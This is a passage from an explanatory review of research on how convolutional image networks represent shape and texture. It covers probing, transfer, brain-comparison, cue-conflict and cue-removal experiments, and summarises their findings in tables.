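The probe may only add up weighted activations, because a more powerful decoder might do the recognising itself. Suppose two units have activations h_1 and h_2, each 1 when active and 0 when inactive, and a picture shows a cat exactly when one unit is active but not both. The two activations determine the answer, yet no linear probe can read it. A probe that answers "cat" when w_1 × h_1 + w_2 × h_2 exceeds a threshold t must have w_1 > t and w_2 > t to recognise the cats. It must also have t ≥ 0 to avoid answering "cat" when both units are inactive. But then w_1 + w_2 > 2t ≥ t, so it wrongly answers "cat" when both are active. If the next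 layer has a unit that computes "one but not both", a probe on that layer will succeed.

Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that a layer never adds information about the image, since the network computes it entirely from the layer before. So when probes do better on later layers, the information has become easier to read.

### Class accuracy rises with depth

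Alain and Bengio attached probes to the 16 blocks of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the error rates of some of these probes on new images.

| Where the probe reads | Units | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
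| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each unit's feature map into a single number. A probe on block 16 therefore gets eight times as many inputs as a probe on block 1, which gives it an advantage. But the error also falls among blocks of the same size, for example from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, so the number of inputs can't fully explain the drop. A probe on the raw pixels had an error of 99%, but pooling left it only three inputs, one per colour, so this is a poor test of what the pixels contain.

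Training does not directly optimize for the steady improvement, because the error formula applies only to the final output. The improvement fits the hierarchical account and the texture hypothesis equally well, since a layer that detects many kinds of fur, feathers and metal would also make ImageNet classes easier to separate.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the information, as the ear unit in the first section illustrated. The probe learns weights for the experimenter's task, and these differ from the weights the network learned for its own task.

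### Features that transfer to new classes

Transfer experiments test whether a layer's features are useful for a task they weren't trained on. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on the other set of classes. If the new network performs as well as one trained entirely on those classes, the copied features are general.

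In a control experiment, the copied layers came from a network trained on the same classes. Freezing the first three to six layers still lowered accuracy, most of all at four or five, even though every copied feature suited the task. Neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during training, and the retrained upper layers couldn't recover that fit. Without the control, this drop would have looked like evidence that middle layers are specific to their classes.

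Yosinski and colleagues found that features from layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly to new classes. Performance dropped slightly with layer 3 and more with layers 4 to 7. Most of the drop at layers 3 to 5 came from separating layers that had been trained together, while most of the drop at layers 6 and 7 came from features specific to the original classes. Features also transferred less well when the researchers split the classes into man-made and natural objects instead of dividing them at random.

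So the early layers of a network trained on 500 classes preserve the information needed to recognise 500 others, at least in photographs. This is some evidence against the idea that mistakes typically start at the low-level stage. The change from general to specific features again fits both accounts of the later layers, because a fur detector is useful for recognising animals but much less so for furniture.

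### Shape and texture in the same layer

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to measure shape and texture separately. They repainted photographs in five textures with a style-transfer algorithm, which changes an image's surface detail but keeps its layout. Two versions of one photograph in different textures formed a shape pair, and two different objects in the same texture formed a texture pair. If a unit's activations for the two members of a shape pair are correlated across many pairs, the unit tracks something that repainting preserves. They added up the correlations for each kind of pair over a layer's units and converted the totals into shares of the layer for shape, texture and everything else. These shares are estimates, not counts of units that encode only shape or only texture.

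They also froze the network and trained small read-out modules, which work like probes but make a prediction for every position in the image. One module predicted whether each pixel belonged to an object, and another predicted the object's class. The table shows their scores for the five stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The scores are intersections over union, as in Network Dissection, so 100% is a perfect match.

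| Stage | Share for shape | Share for texture | Outline score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

Shape has a larger share of the later stages than of the earlier ones, but even in the last stage texture's share is about twice as large as shape's. The balance depends on training. Islam and colleagues analysed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images repainted so that texture no longer predicts the class, and found that shape had 26.2% of the last stage and texture 23.3%. Nearly all of the difference from the ordinary network was in the last two stages.

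However, "shape" in this measurement includes many local features. Islam and colleagues also tested versions of Brendel and Bethge's network, which processes the image only in small patches. With patches just 9 pixels wide, its last stage still had the equivalent of 276 shape units out of 2,048, compared with 349 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Such patches are too small to contain the outline of a whole animal, but repainting leaves many short contours in place, and units that respond to them count towards shape. The small difference of 73 units is a better guide to what the larger receptive field adds.

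The outline scores may be weaker evidence of global shape than they seem, because the read-out module can find an outline by deciding point by point whether a patch looks like an object or like background. Fur against grass is often enough for that. On ordinary photographs, the frozen ImageNet network scored 79.8% with a slightly larger read-out module, close to the 82.2% of a network trained end to end for the outline task, while an untrained network scored 58.0%. On repainted images, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7% for outlines and 8.5% for classes, compared with 60.3% and 26.4% for the network trained on repainted images. Either the read-out had depended on texture in the ordinary photographs, or the repainted ones were too unfamiliar for the ImageNet network to process well.

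### Which features a network keeps

In photographs, nobody controls how well shape, texture and colour each predict the label, so Hermann and Lampinen made their own images for *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of the three features and used probes to see what happened to the other two.

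Before any training, probes could read all three features well above chance from the upper layers. The effect was stronger for images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, where the large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random filters preserve much of the image, so reading shape from a trained network with a probe does not show that the network learned shape. The probe's accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network of the same design.

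Training made the feature the network had to classify easier to read. Irrelevant features became harder to read than before training, but probes could still recover them more accurately than chance. This is direct evidence of the method's main weakness, which is that a probe can find features that have no value for the task.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two features each predict the label perfectly, so the network could use either, and found that it mainly represented one. When the features were colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less readable in some layers than it had been before training. When they were shape and texture, the network favoured shape. In both cases, the favoured feature had been easier to read from the untrained network.

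This preference for shape over texture means that convolution alone doesn't make networks prefer texture, and that the preference depends on the images. The textures here were artificial, so the result doesn't predict how networks treat natural textures such as fur. Networks trained on ImageNet also don't always rely on the feature that is easiest to decode. They tend to classify by texture, but Hermann and Lampinen cite an earlier finding by Hermann and Kornblith that shape is easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of such a network.

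A last experiment used strings of 32 zeros and ones and a small network without convolutions. One feature was easy: a single weighted sum could extract it. The other was hard and required the "one but not both" calculation described above. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on the easy one, even though this made it less accurate than it could have been. Probes could read the easy feature even when it was useless, but could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. If this carries over to images, being able to decode a feature is stronger evidence that the network uses it when the feature is complex than when it is simple.

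### Low-level information in late layers

Guest and Love (2019), in *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, tested the simplest version of the hierarchical view, that edges and colours belong to early layers and objects to late ones. They used Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and showed it 81 Gabor patches (small blurred patches of stripes) that varied in orientation and spatial frequency. In every layer, the two main directions along which the activations varied corresponded to orientation and frequency.

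To measure precision, Guest and Love put one striped patch on the left of an image and compared the activations with those for each of 81 patches on the right. If a layer represents the stripes precisely wherever they appear, the identical patch should be the best match. The match improved in later layers, and Guest and Love conclude that the network represents even simple features best in those layers. They call this an inverted pyramid, with more features available at each higher level.

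The comparison also favours layers that ignore position. In an early layer, the same stripes activate different entries of the feature map when they appear on the left and on the right, however accurately the layer records their angle. Guest and Love's results therefore show that late layers keep orientation and frequency and make them less dependent on position. It is less certain that late layers record the angle itself more finely. Either way, depth does not remove low-level information, and a late layer that represents an object may still base its output on stripes or colour.

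Guest and Love found that the balance between colour and shape does change with depth. They gave the network an object, a second object that matched its shape, and a third that matched its colour. In early layers, the activations for the original object were more similar to those for the colour match. From about layer 13 onwards, they were more similar to those for the shape match.

### Comparing layers with the visual cortex

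Another way to interpret a layer is to compare it with a brain that recognises objects well. The standard method works like a probe but predicts neural responses instead of a label. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network, then find the weighted sum of a layer's activations that best matches the recordings at one electrode site. They fit the weights on some of the images and test the prediction on the rest. Because a neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same, they score the prediction against the explainable variance, which excludes this noise. If the responses at a site have a variance of 100 and 20 of that is noise, a prediction that accounts for 40 of the remaining 80 scores 50%.

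*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) applied this to 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The 5,760 images showed animals, cars, faces and other objects in varied poses on unrelated backgrounds. The top layer of the best convolutional network explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in the sites' responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and each layer predicted those responses better than the layer below. Intermediate layers were good at predicting responses in V4, a middle stage of the visual system.

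Yamins and colleagues never trained this network on neural data. Among thousands of simpler networks, those that classified objects better also tended to predict the neurons better. The correlation was 0.78 among networks optimised for classification. But a hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted the neurons less well than the network did, so the network and the cortex also share some structure within categories.

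Whether higher layers match later visual areas depends on what the network has learned. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many tasks and reports that the layer that best fits V4 is usually higher than the one that best fits V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The difference disappeared for an untrained network and for networks trained on certain tasks, such as detecting two-dimensional edges.

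Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object that good predictions don't show a shared mechanism, because the image sets don't test which features produce them. Suppose a neuron responds to the outline of a dog and a network unit responds to fur. In a set of photographs of dogs and cars, both are active only for the dogs, so the unit predicts the neuron very well. To tell them apart, the set would need something like a picture of a smooth porcelain dog, which would activate the neuron but not the unit. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that change one property at a time, and they argue that networks explain almost no results from psychological experiments of this kind.

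In *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) also found limited agreement between 14 convolutional networks and scans of people's brains. They measured how differently a brain region responded to each pair of object categories, did the same for each network layer, and correlated the two lists of differences. With eight categories, each list had 28 entries. A layer counted as fully capturing a region if it agreed with people's brains as well as their brains agreed with each other.

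In most of the networks, early layers resembled early visual areas and late layers resembled later ones, as expected. For ordinary pictures of objects, some networks fully captured the early areas, but none fully captured the higher areas that process objects. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted images did not remove the shortfall. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam had only six to ten participants in each experiment, but their result is a problem for anyone who cites the brain as evidence that late layers represent objects as people do, because the match is weakest in the areas that process objects. Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023) found in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* that the response of human object areas to two objects together is close to the average of the responses to each alone, while convolutional networks represent pairs differently.

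Defenders of the networks reply that the critics have no better model, although Bowers and colleagues list some alternative approaches. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that networks provide a general framework that researchers can extend, and that it already covers a broad range of representations without ignoring individual psychological effects. Networks also behave like people in some controlled experiments. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports the same behaviour in both when experimenters manipulate stimulus energy. However, the paper suggests that the stimulus itself may cause the similarity, so even matching behaviour in a controlled test may not reveal a common mechanism.

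Yamins and colleagues found that networks that classified better also matched biology better, but their networks were small by later standards, and the link may not hold for stronger ones. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argues that networks' strategies have become less like people's as the networks have grown larger and more accurate. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) repeats the call for experiments designed to expose differences, and quotes researchers who blame peer review for rewarding findings of similarity.

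### Decoding and claim (a)

Claim (a), that no unit represents anything above local patterns, is about individual units, so a probe that combines 2,048 of them can't refute it. But a weighted sum of the units in ResNet-50's last block gives the right class for 69% of photographs, compared with 6% for the first block. So even if claim (a) is true, the late layers as a whole group together photographs that differ greatly in their pixels.

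This grouping would count as a high-level representation only if it tracked the object rather than a surface feature that usually comes with it, such as fur. Training and testing a probe on photographs can't distinguish the two, because nearly all the cats have fur. A stricter test would be to train the probe on photographs and then apply it, without retraining, to silhouettes and line drawings. If it still recognised the cats, researchers could remove the combination of activations it relies on, much as Bau and colleagues removed units, and check whether the network's own label changes.

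## Experiments that set shape against texture

In a photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate the same label. In their 2018 study of texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two indicate different labels, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The label a network gives this image shows whether it relied on the shape (cat) or the texture (elephant). These images are also statistically closer to photographs than silhouettes and edge drawings are, so unfamiliarity is less of a problem.

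### How the conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues made the images with an algorithm called style transfer. It runs a photograph of an object and a picture of a texture through a convolutional network, then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations match both. To keep the photograph's layout, it matches the photograph's activations position by position. To copy the texture, it matches a table called a Gram matrix, which has an entry for each pair of units in a layer:

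G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) × F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the activation of unit i at position p. Suppose a unit for grey and a unit for wrinkles are both 1 at the same three positions and 0 everywhere else. Their entry in the matrix is 3, and it would still be 3 if those three positions were elsewhere in the image. The matrix records that grey and wrinkles occur together but not where, so matching it gives the cat the texture of elephant skin without giving it an elephant's shape.

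The objects came from 16 categories. Five were animals, such as bears and elephants, five were vehicles, such as boats and airplanes, and six were everyday objects, such as bottles, clocks and knives. Each category had ten photographs and three textures. For animals, the textures were mostly skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no obvious texture, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures crowded with bottles or clocks. They kept only photographs and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. They did not count the 80 images with matching shape and texture.

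Ten people classified the images. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits further processing in the visual system, which makes the comparison with a network fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons to show which object they had seen. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image and its appendix gives 200, but only 200 fits the stated trial length.

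The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N_texture is the number that match the texture's. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of the conflict images, the texture in 48.4% and neither in the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias, N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture), is therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

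Geirhos and colleagues obtained these results:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages are shares of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, so they leave out every answer that matched neither. The 95.9% for people means that 95.9% of those answers matched the shape, not that people recognised the shape in 95.9% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

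ResNet-50 gave a picture of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Its next most probable labels were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. It gave the same three labels, in the same order, to a picture of elephant skin alone. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told a different group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

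### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture comes from the training images. They gave every image in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that surface detail no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original images.

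A network trained on stylised images also recognised photographs well, but one trained on photographs did poorly on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The network trained on stylised images scored 79.0% on new stylised images and 82.6% on photographs. The one trained on photographs scored 92.9% on photographs and only 16.4% on stylised images. Repainting removes most of the evidence in small patches, since a version of Brendel and Bethge's network limited to patches 9 pixels wide scored 70.0% on photographs but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images.

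A network trained only on stylised images had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on photographs, compared with 76.1% for one trained on photographs. Training on both and then fine-tuning on photographs gave 76.7%. So convolutional networks can classify by shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to encourage it.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in ordinary training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct label. On large letters built from small copies of another letter, both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

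Hermann and colleagues then examined augmentation, which alters training images at random. A standard method crops each photograph to between 8% and 100% of its area. A small crop of a dog may show only fur, which makes the outline a less reliable guide to the label. When they cropped around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

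Other alterations made texture less reliable. In the table, each row adds a change to those in the rows above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
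| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of images for which the network gave the shape answer more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias was not due only to fewer texture answers. These variations are everyday ones, unlike paintings, and they were enough to make the network choose shape most of the time. But the later steps reduced accuracy on photographs by several points.

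The training objective mattered less. A network trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

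Architecture also had small effects. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaces convolution with attention, in which each position gathers information from nearby positions according to their content. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, so convolution itself is unlikely to be the cause of the bias toward texture.

They also used linear probes to check whether networks that answered by texture still contained information about shape. A probe on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained with centre crops identified the shape of conflict images with 66.2% accuracy and the texture with 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network's own classifier named the shape in only 16.3% of the images. Even allowing for the probe's training on this task, much of the shape information reaches the late layers without determining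 the label. Probe accuracy for shape was lower after the network pooled its final feature maps, which suggests that some shape information is lost close to the output.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object that winning a conflict is not the same as being important for ordinary recognition. A cue may win because it is conspicuous. They also found three faults in the design of the conflict test:

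- The texture carries colour and pieces of shape with it. In a boat painted with the texture of chairs, contours of chairs remain visible.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. An airplane may fill a quarter of the picture while the clock texture fills all of it, so a network that adds up evidence across positions receives more evidence for "clock".
- The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

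A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about backgrounds. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias weakened. However, they considered these images harder to interpret because the texture and the outline are less clearly separate cues.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue from a photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the patches. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, breaks up global shape, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up many parts of objects. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, smoothing fine detail but keeping strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the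 image to grey.

The experiment used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, with a "not clear" button for images they couldn't recognise. The results are given as relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the intact ones. The standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of intact images correctly and about 26.3% after 6 × 6 shuffling, so its relative accuracy was 26.3 / 95.4, or 27.6%.

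| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

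The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after 6 × 6 shuffling. This is the main evidence for Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after shuffling, without changing its architecture. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, did slightly better, but EfficientNet, which is also modern and convolutional, kept only 24%. The network that matched people most closely was a version of CLIP that processes images with a vision transformer, in which patches exchange information through attention.

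How much a network relies on shape, texture or colour also depends on the kind of images it is trained on. In further tests, ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

The comparison included only twenty participants, and the choice of images may have affected it. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so the set probably over-represents the cues such networks use well. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between patches. Some modern training methods blank out squares of the images, which may make a network less sensitive to such edges without changing how it uses shape.

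The bilateral filter also weakened texture much less than shuffling weakened shape. On Burgert and colleagues' measures, where the intact image scores 1, the filter left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80. Shuffling with a 6 × 6 grid left a shape score of only 0.18 and did not reduce the texture score. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it depended equally on both cues.

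### One network, two names

Part of the dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes if they repeat, as in a picture full of bottles. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of an object's parts as shape.

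The conflict test and the removal test can label the same behaviour in opposite ways. For example, a network that recognises clocks by their hands and numerals, wherever these appear, would classify an airplane covered in clock faces as a clock, which counts as a texture answer in the conflict test. The same network would fail on a photograph of one large clock cut into 36 shuffled pieces, because the cuts run through the hands and numerals, and the removal test counts this failure as reliance on local shape.

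The studies' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks seldom follow an object's overall shape when its surface belongs to another class. In Burgert and colleagues' test, a standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after 3 × 3 shuffling. Neither result suggests that the network depends heavily on the whole outline. Researchers still dispute whether it depends more on fine surface detail, such as fur, or on the contours of parts, such as ears.

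### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare the loss of shape and texture at equal strength. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements, chosen by hand instead of learned by a network. They then calculated how well these measurements separate the 16 categories:

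J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

damage = 1 − J_changed / J_intact

If J is 2 for the intact photographs and 1.5 after blurring, the damage is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. A fair comparison uses a shape distortion that also does 0.25 of damage. Jiang and colleagues distorted texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a warp that bends the image like a rubber sheet. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

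This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but Jiang and colleagues both changed the operations and matched their strength. Blur softens contours more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost shape. At one typical setting, blur reduced a measure of contour preservation to 57% of its original value. The damage score may also miss differences that matter to networks or people. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the operations, networks and images they tested.

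Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the conflict images and the score. They asked 88 participants to identify the shape in some of the original conflict images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. This weakens the comparison with people, because people are unlikely to choose a texture they can't recognise, so the 95.9% may partly reflect unrecognisable textures.

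The score also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes named the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. When only the test's own categories were allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the test's categories.

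The replacement test presents shape and texture in purer form, using ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry. The score for each cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's full list of answers, so a correct label scores 1 in first place and 0.01 in hundredth. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

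Despite that result, the conflict test may still be right about conflicts. A network may recognise an hourglass by its shape and a strawberry by its surface, and still follow the surface when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also support their test by showing that it gives the results they expected from various training methods, which is weak evidence if those expectations are in doubt.

### A visual diet modelled on childhood

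Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images altered to match measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. As training went on, the images became sharper and more colourful and showed more faint detail. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted every component weaker than a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated age increased.

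On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained a network on a version of the diet that favoured accuracy, and it had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. A version that favoured shape raised the shape bias to 90%, close to the human figure. An intermediate version produced a shape bias of 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

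Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier work had emphasised. Training with only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for only the development of sharpness. Lu and colleagues explain that strong low-frequency components mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Applying the same alterations in random order produced a weaker preference for shape.

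Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a larger, abstract shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the images, one trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and one trained on the shape-favouring version of the diet in 36.2%. The network trained on stylised images had a high shape bias but did only slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had mainly learned to ignore painted-on texture, which is what the conflict images require.

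Other methods act on the network during training. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, penalises a ResNet-50 for extracting local texture and reports that its texture bias fell from 55.1% to 29.7%. Geirhos and colleagues measured a much higher bias of 77.9% for a ResNet-50 than Girija's starting value, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

### What each kind of test measures

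Conflict and removal tests can give different results without either being wrong. For example, a hypothetical network could give an animal's label 1 point if the image has that animal's outline and 2 points if it has that animal's skin or fur, then choose the label with the most points.

| Image | Cat | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | 1 | 2 | Elephant |
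| Cat with its fur smoothed away | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat fur with the outline destroyed | 2 | 0 | Cat |

This network has a shape bias of 0% on the conflict test because it always chooses the label that matches the texture. Yet it keeps all its accuracy when texture is removed, because the outline is enough when no texture contradicts it. If a third label, such as "envelope", scored 1.5 on every image, the network would give that label to the smoothed cat, and the removal test would then show that the network relies on fur.

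A conflict test measures whether a network classifies an image by its shape or its texture when both are recognisable but indicate different classes. A removal test measures whether the network can still classify an image from the cues that remain, but the loss of accuracy also depends on how much useful information the change destroys and how unfamiliar the changed image looks. Neither test shows where in the network texture begins to outweigh shape, because both record only the final answer.

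The two tests also give different results for real networks. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained on stylised images lost accuracy much as an ordinary one did when image patches were shuffled. Its training had taught it to prefer shape over texture when the two conflicted, but had not made it more sensitive to the continuity of large contours. The shapes it preferred may have been mostly contours short enough to fit inside a patch.

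## Local parts or the arrangement of the whole object

A network that recognises a cat by its shape may be using the curve of one ear, or the way the ears, back and tail fit together. Two early studies disagreed about which, although their measurements were much closer than their conclusions. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) concluded that convolutional networks trained on photographs learn abstract representations of shape that resemble people's. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that these networks have no access to the overall shape of an object.

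### Figurines, outlines and silhouettes

Kubilius and colleagues tested coloured, grey and silhouette versions of 61 everyday objects from a standard collection of line drawings. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw every picture for 100 milliseconds and picked a name from a list of 657. Three convolutional networks gave one answer per picture. On the coloured drawings, the networks were right about 80 to 90% of the time, and the best of them, GoogLeNet, did as well as people. The networks' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the grey drawings and by about 30 more on the silhouettes, which keep only the outline, to roughly 40%. People also did considerably worse on the silhouettes, but still better than the networks.

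Silhouettes have no texture or internal detail, so the networks must have used contours to classify 40% of them correctly. Some of their mistakes, such as labeling a bee "grasshopper", also suggest this. Others, such as labeling a lion "whistle", have no obvious explanation.

In a second experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented figures that varied in overall proportions (tall, square or wide) and in contour (spiky, smooth or blocky). People group such figures by contour, while comparing raw pixels groups them by proportions. The higher the layer, the more closely the networks' activations followed the human grouping. This is good evidence that the networks do more than compare pixels. But spikes and smooth curves are visible in a small patch, whereas proportions belong to the whole figure, so the experiment is better evidence that the networks represent local shape than that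 they represent global shape.

Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16, on pictures that kept an object's shape but not its usual surface. The table shows how many pictures VGG-19 labelled correctly with its top answer, and how many with any of its top five.

| Pictures | Number | Top answer correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
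| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

AlexNet did worse. Its top five labels included the correct one for none of the glass figurines, one outline and 15 black silhouettes. In informal tests, people easily named the figurines and outlines.

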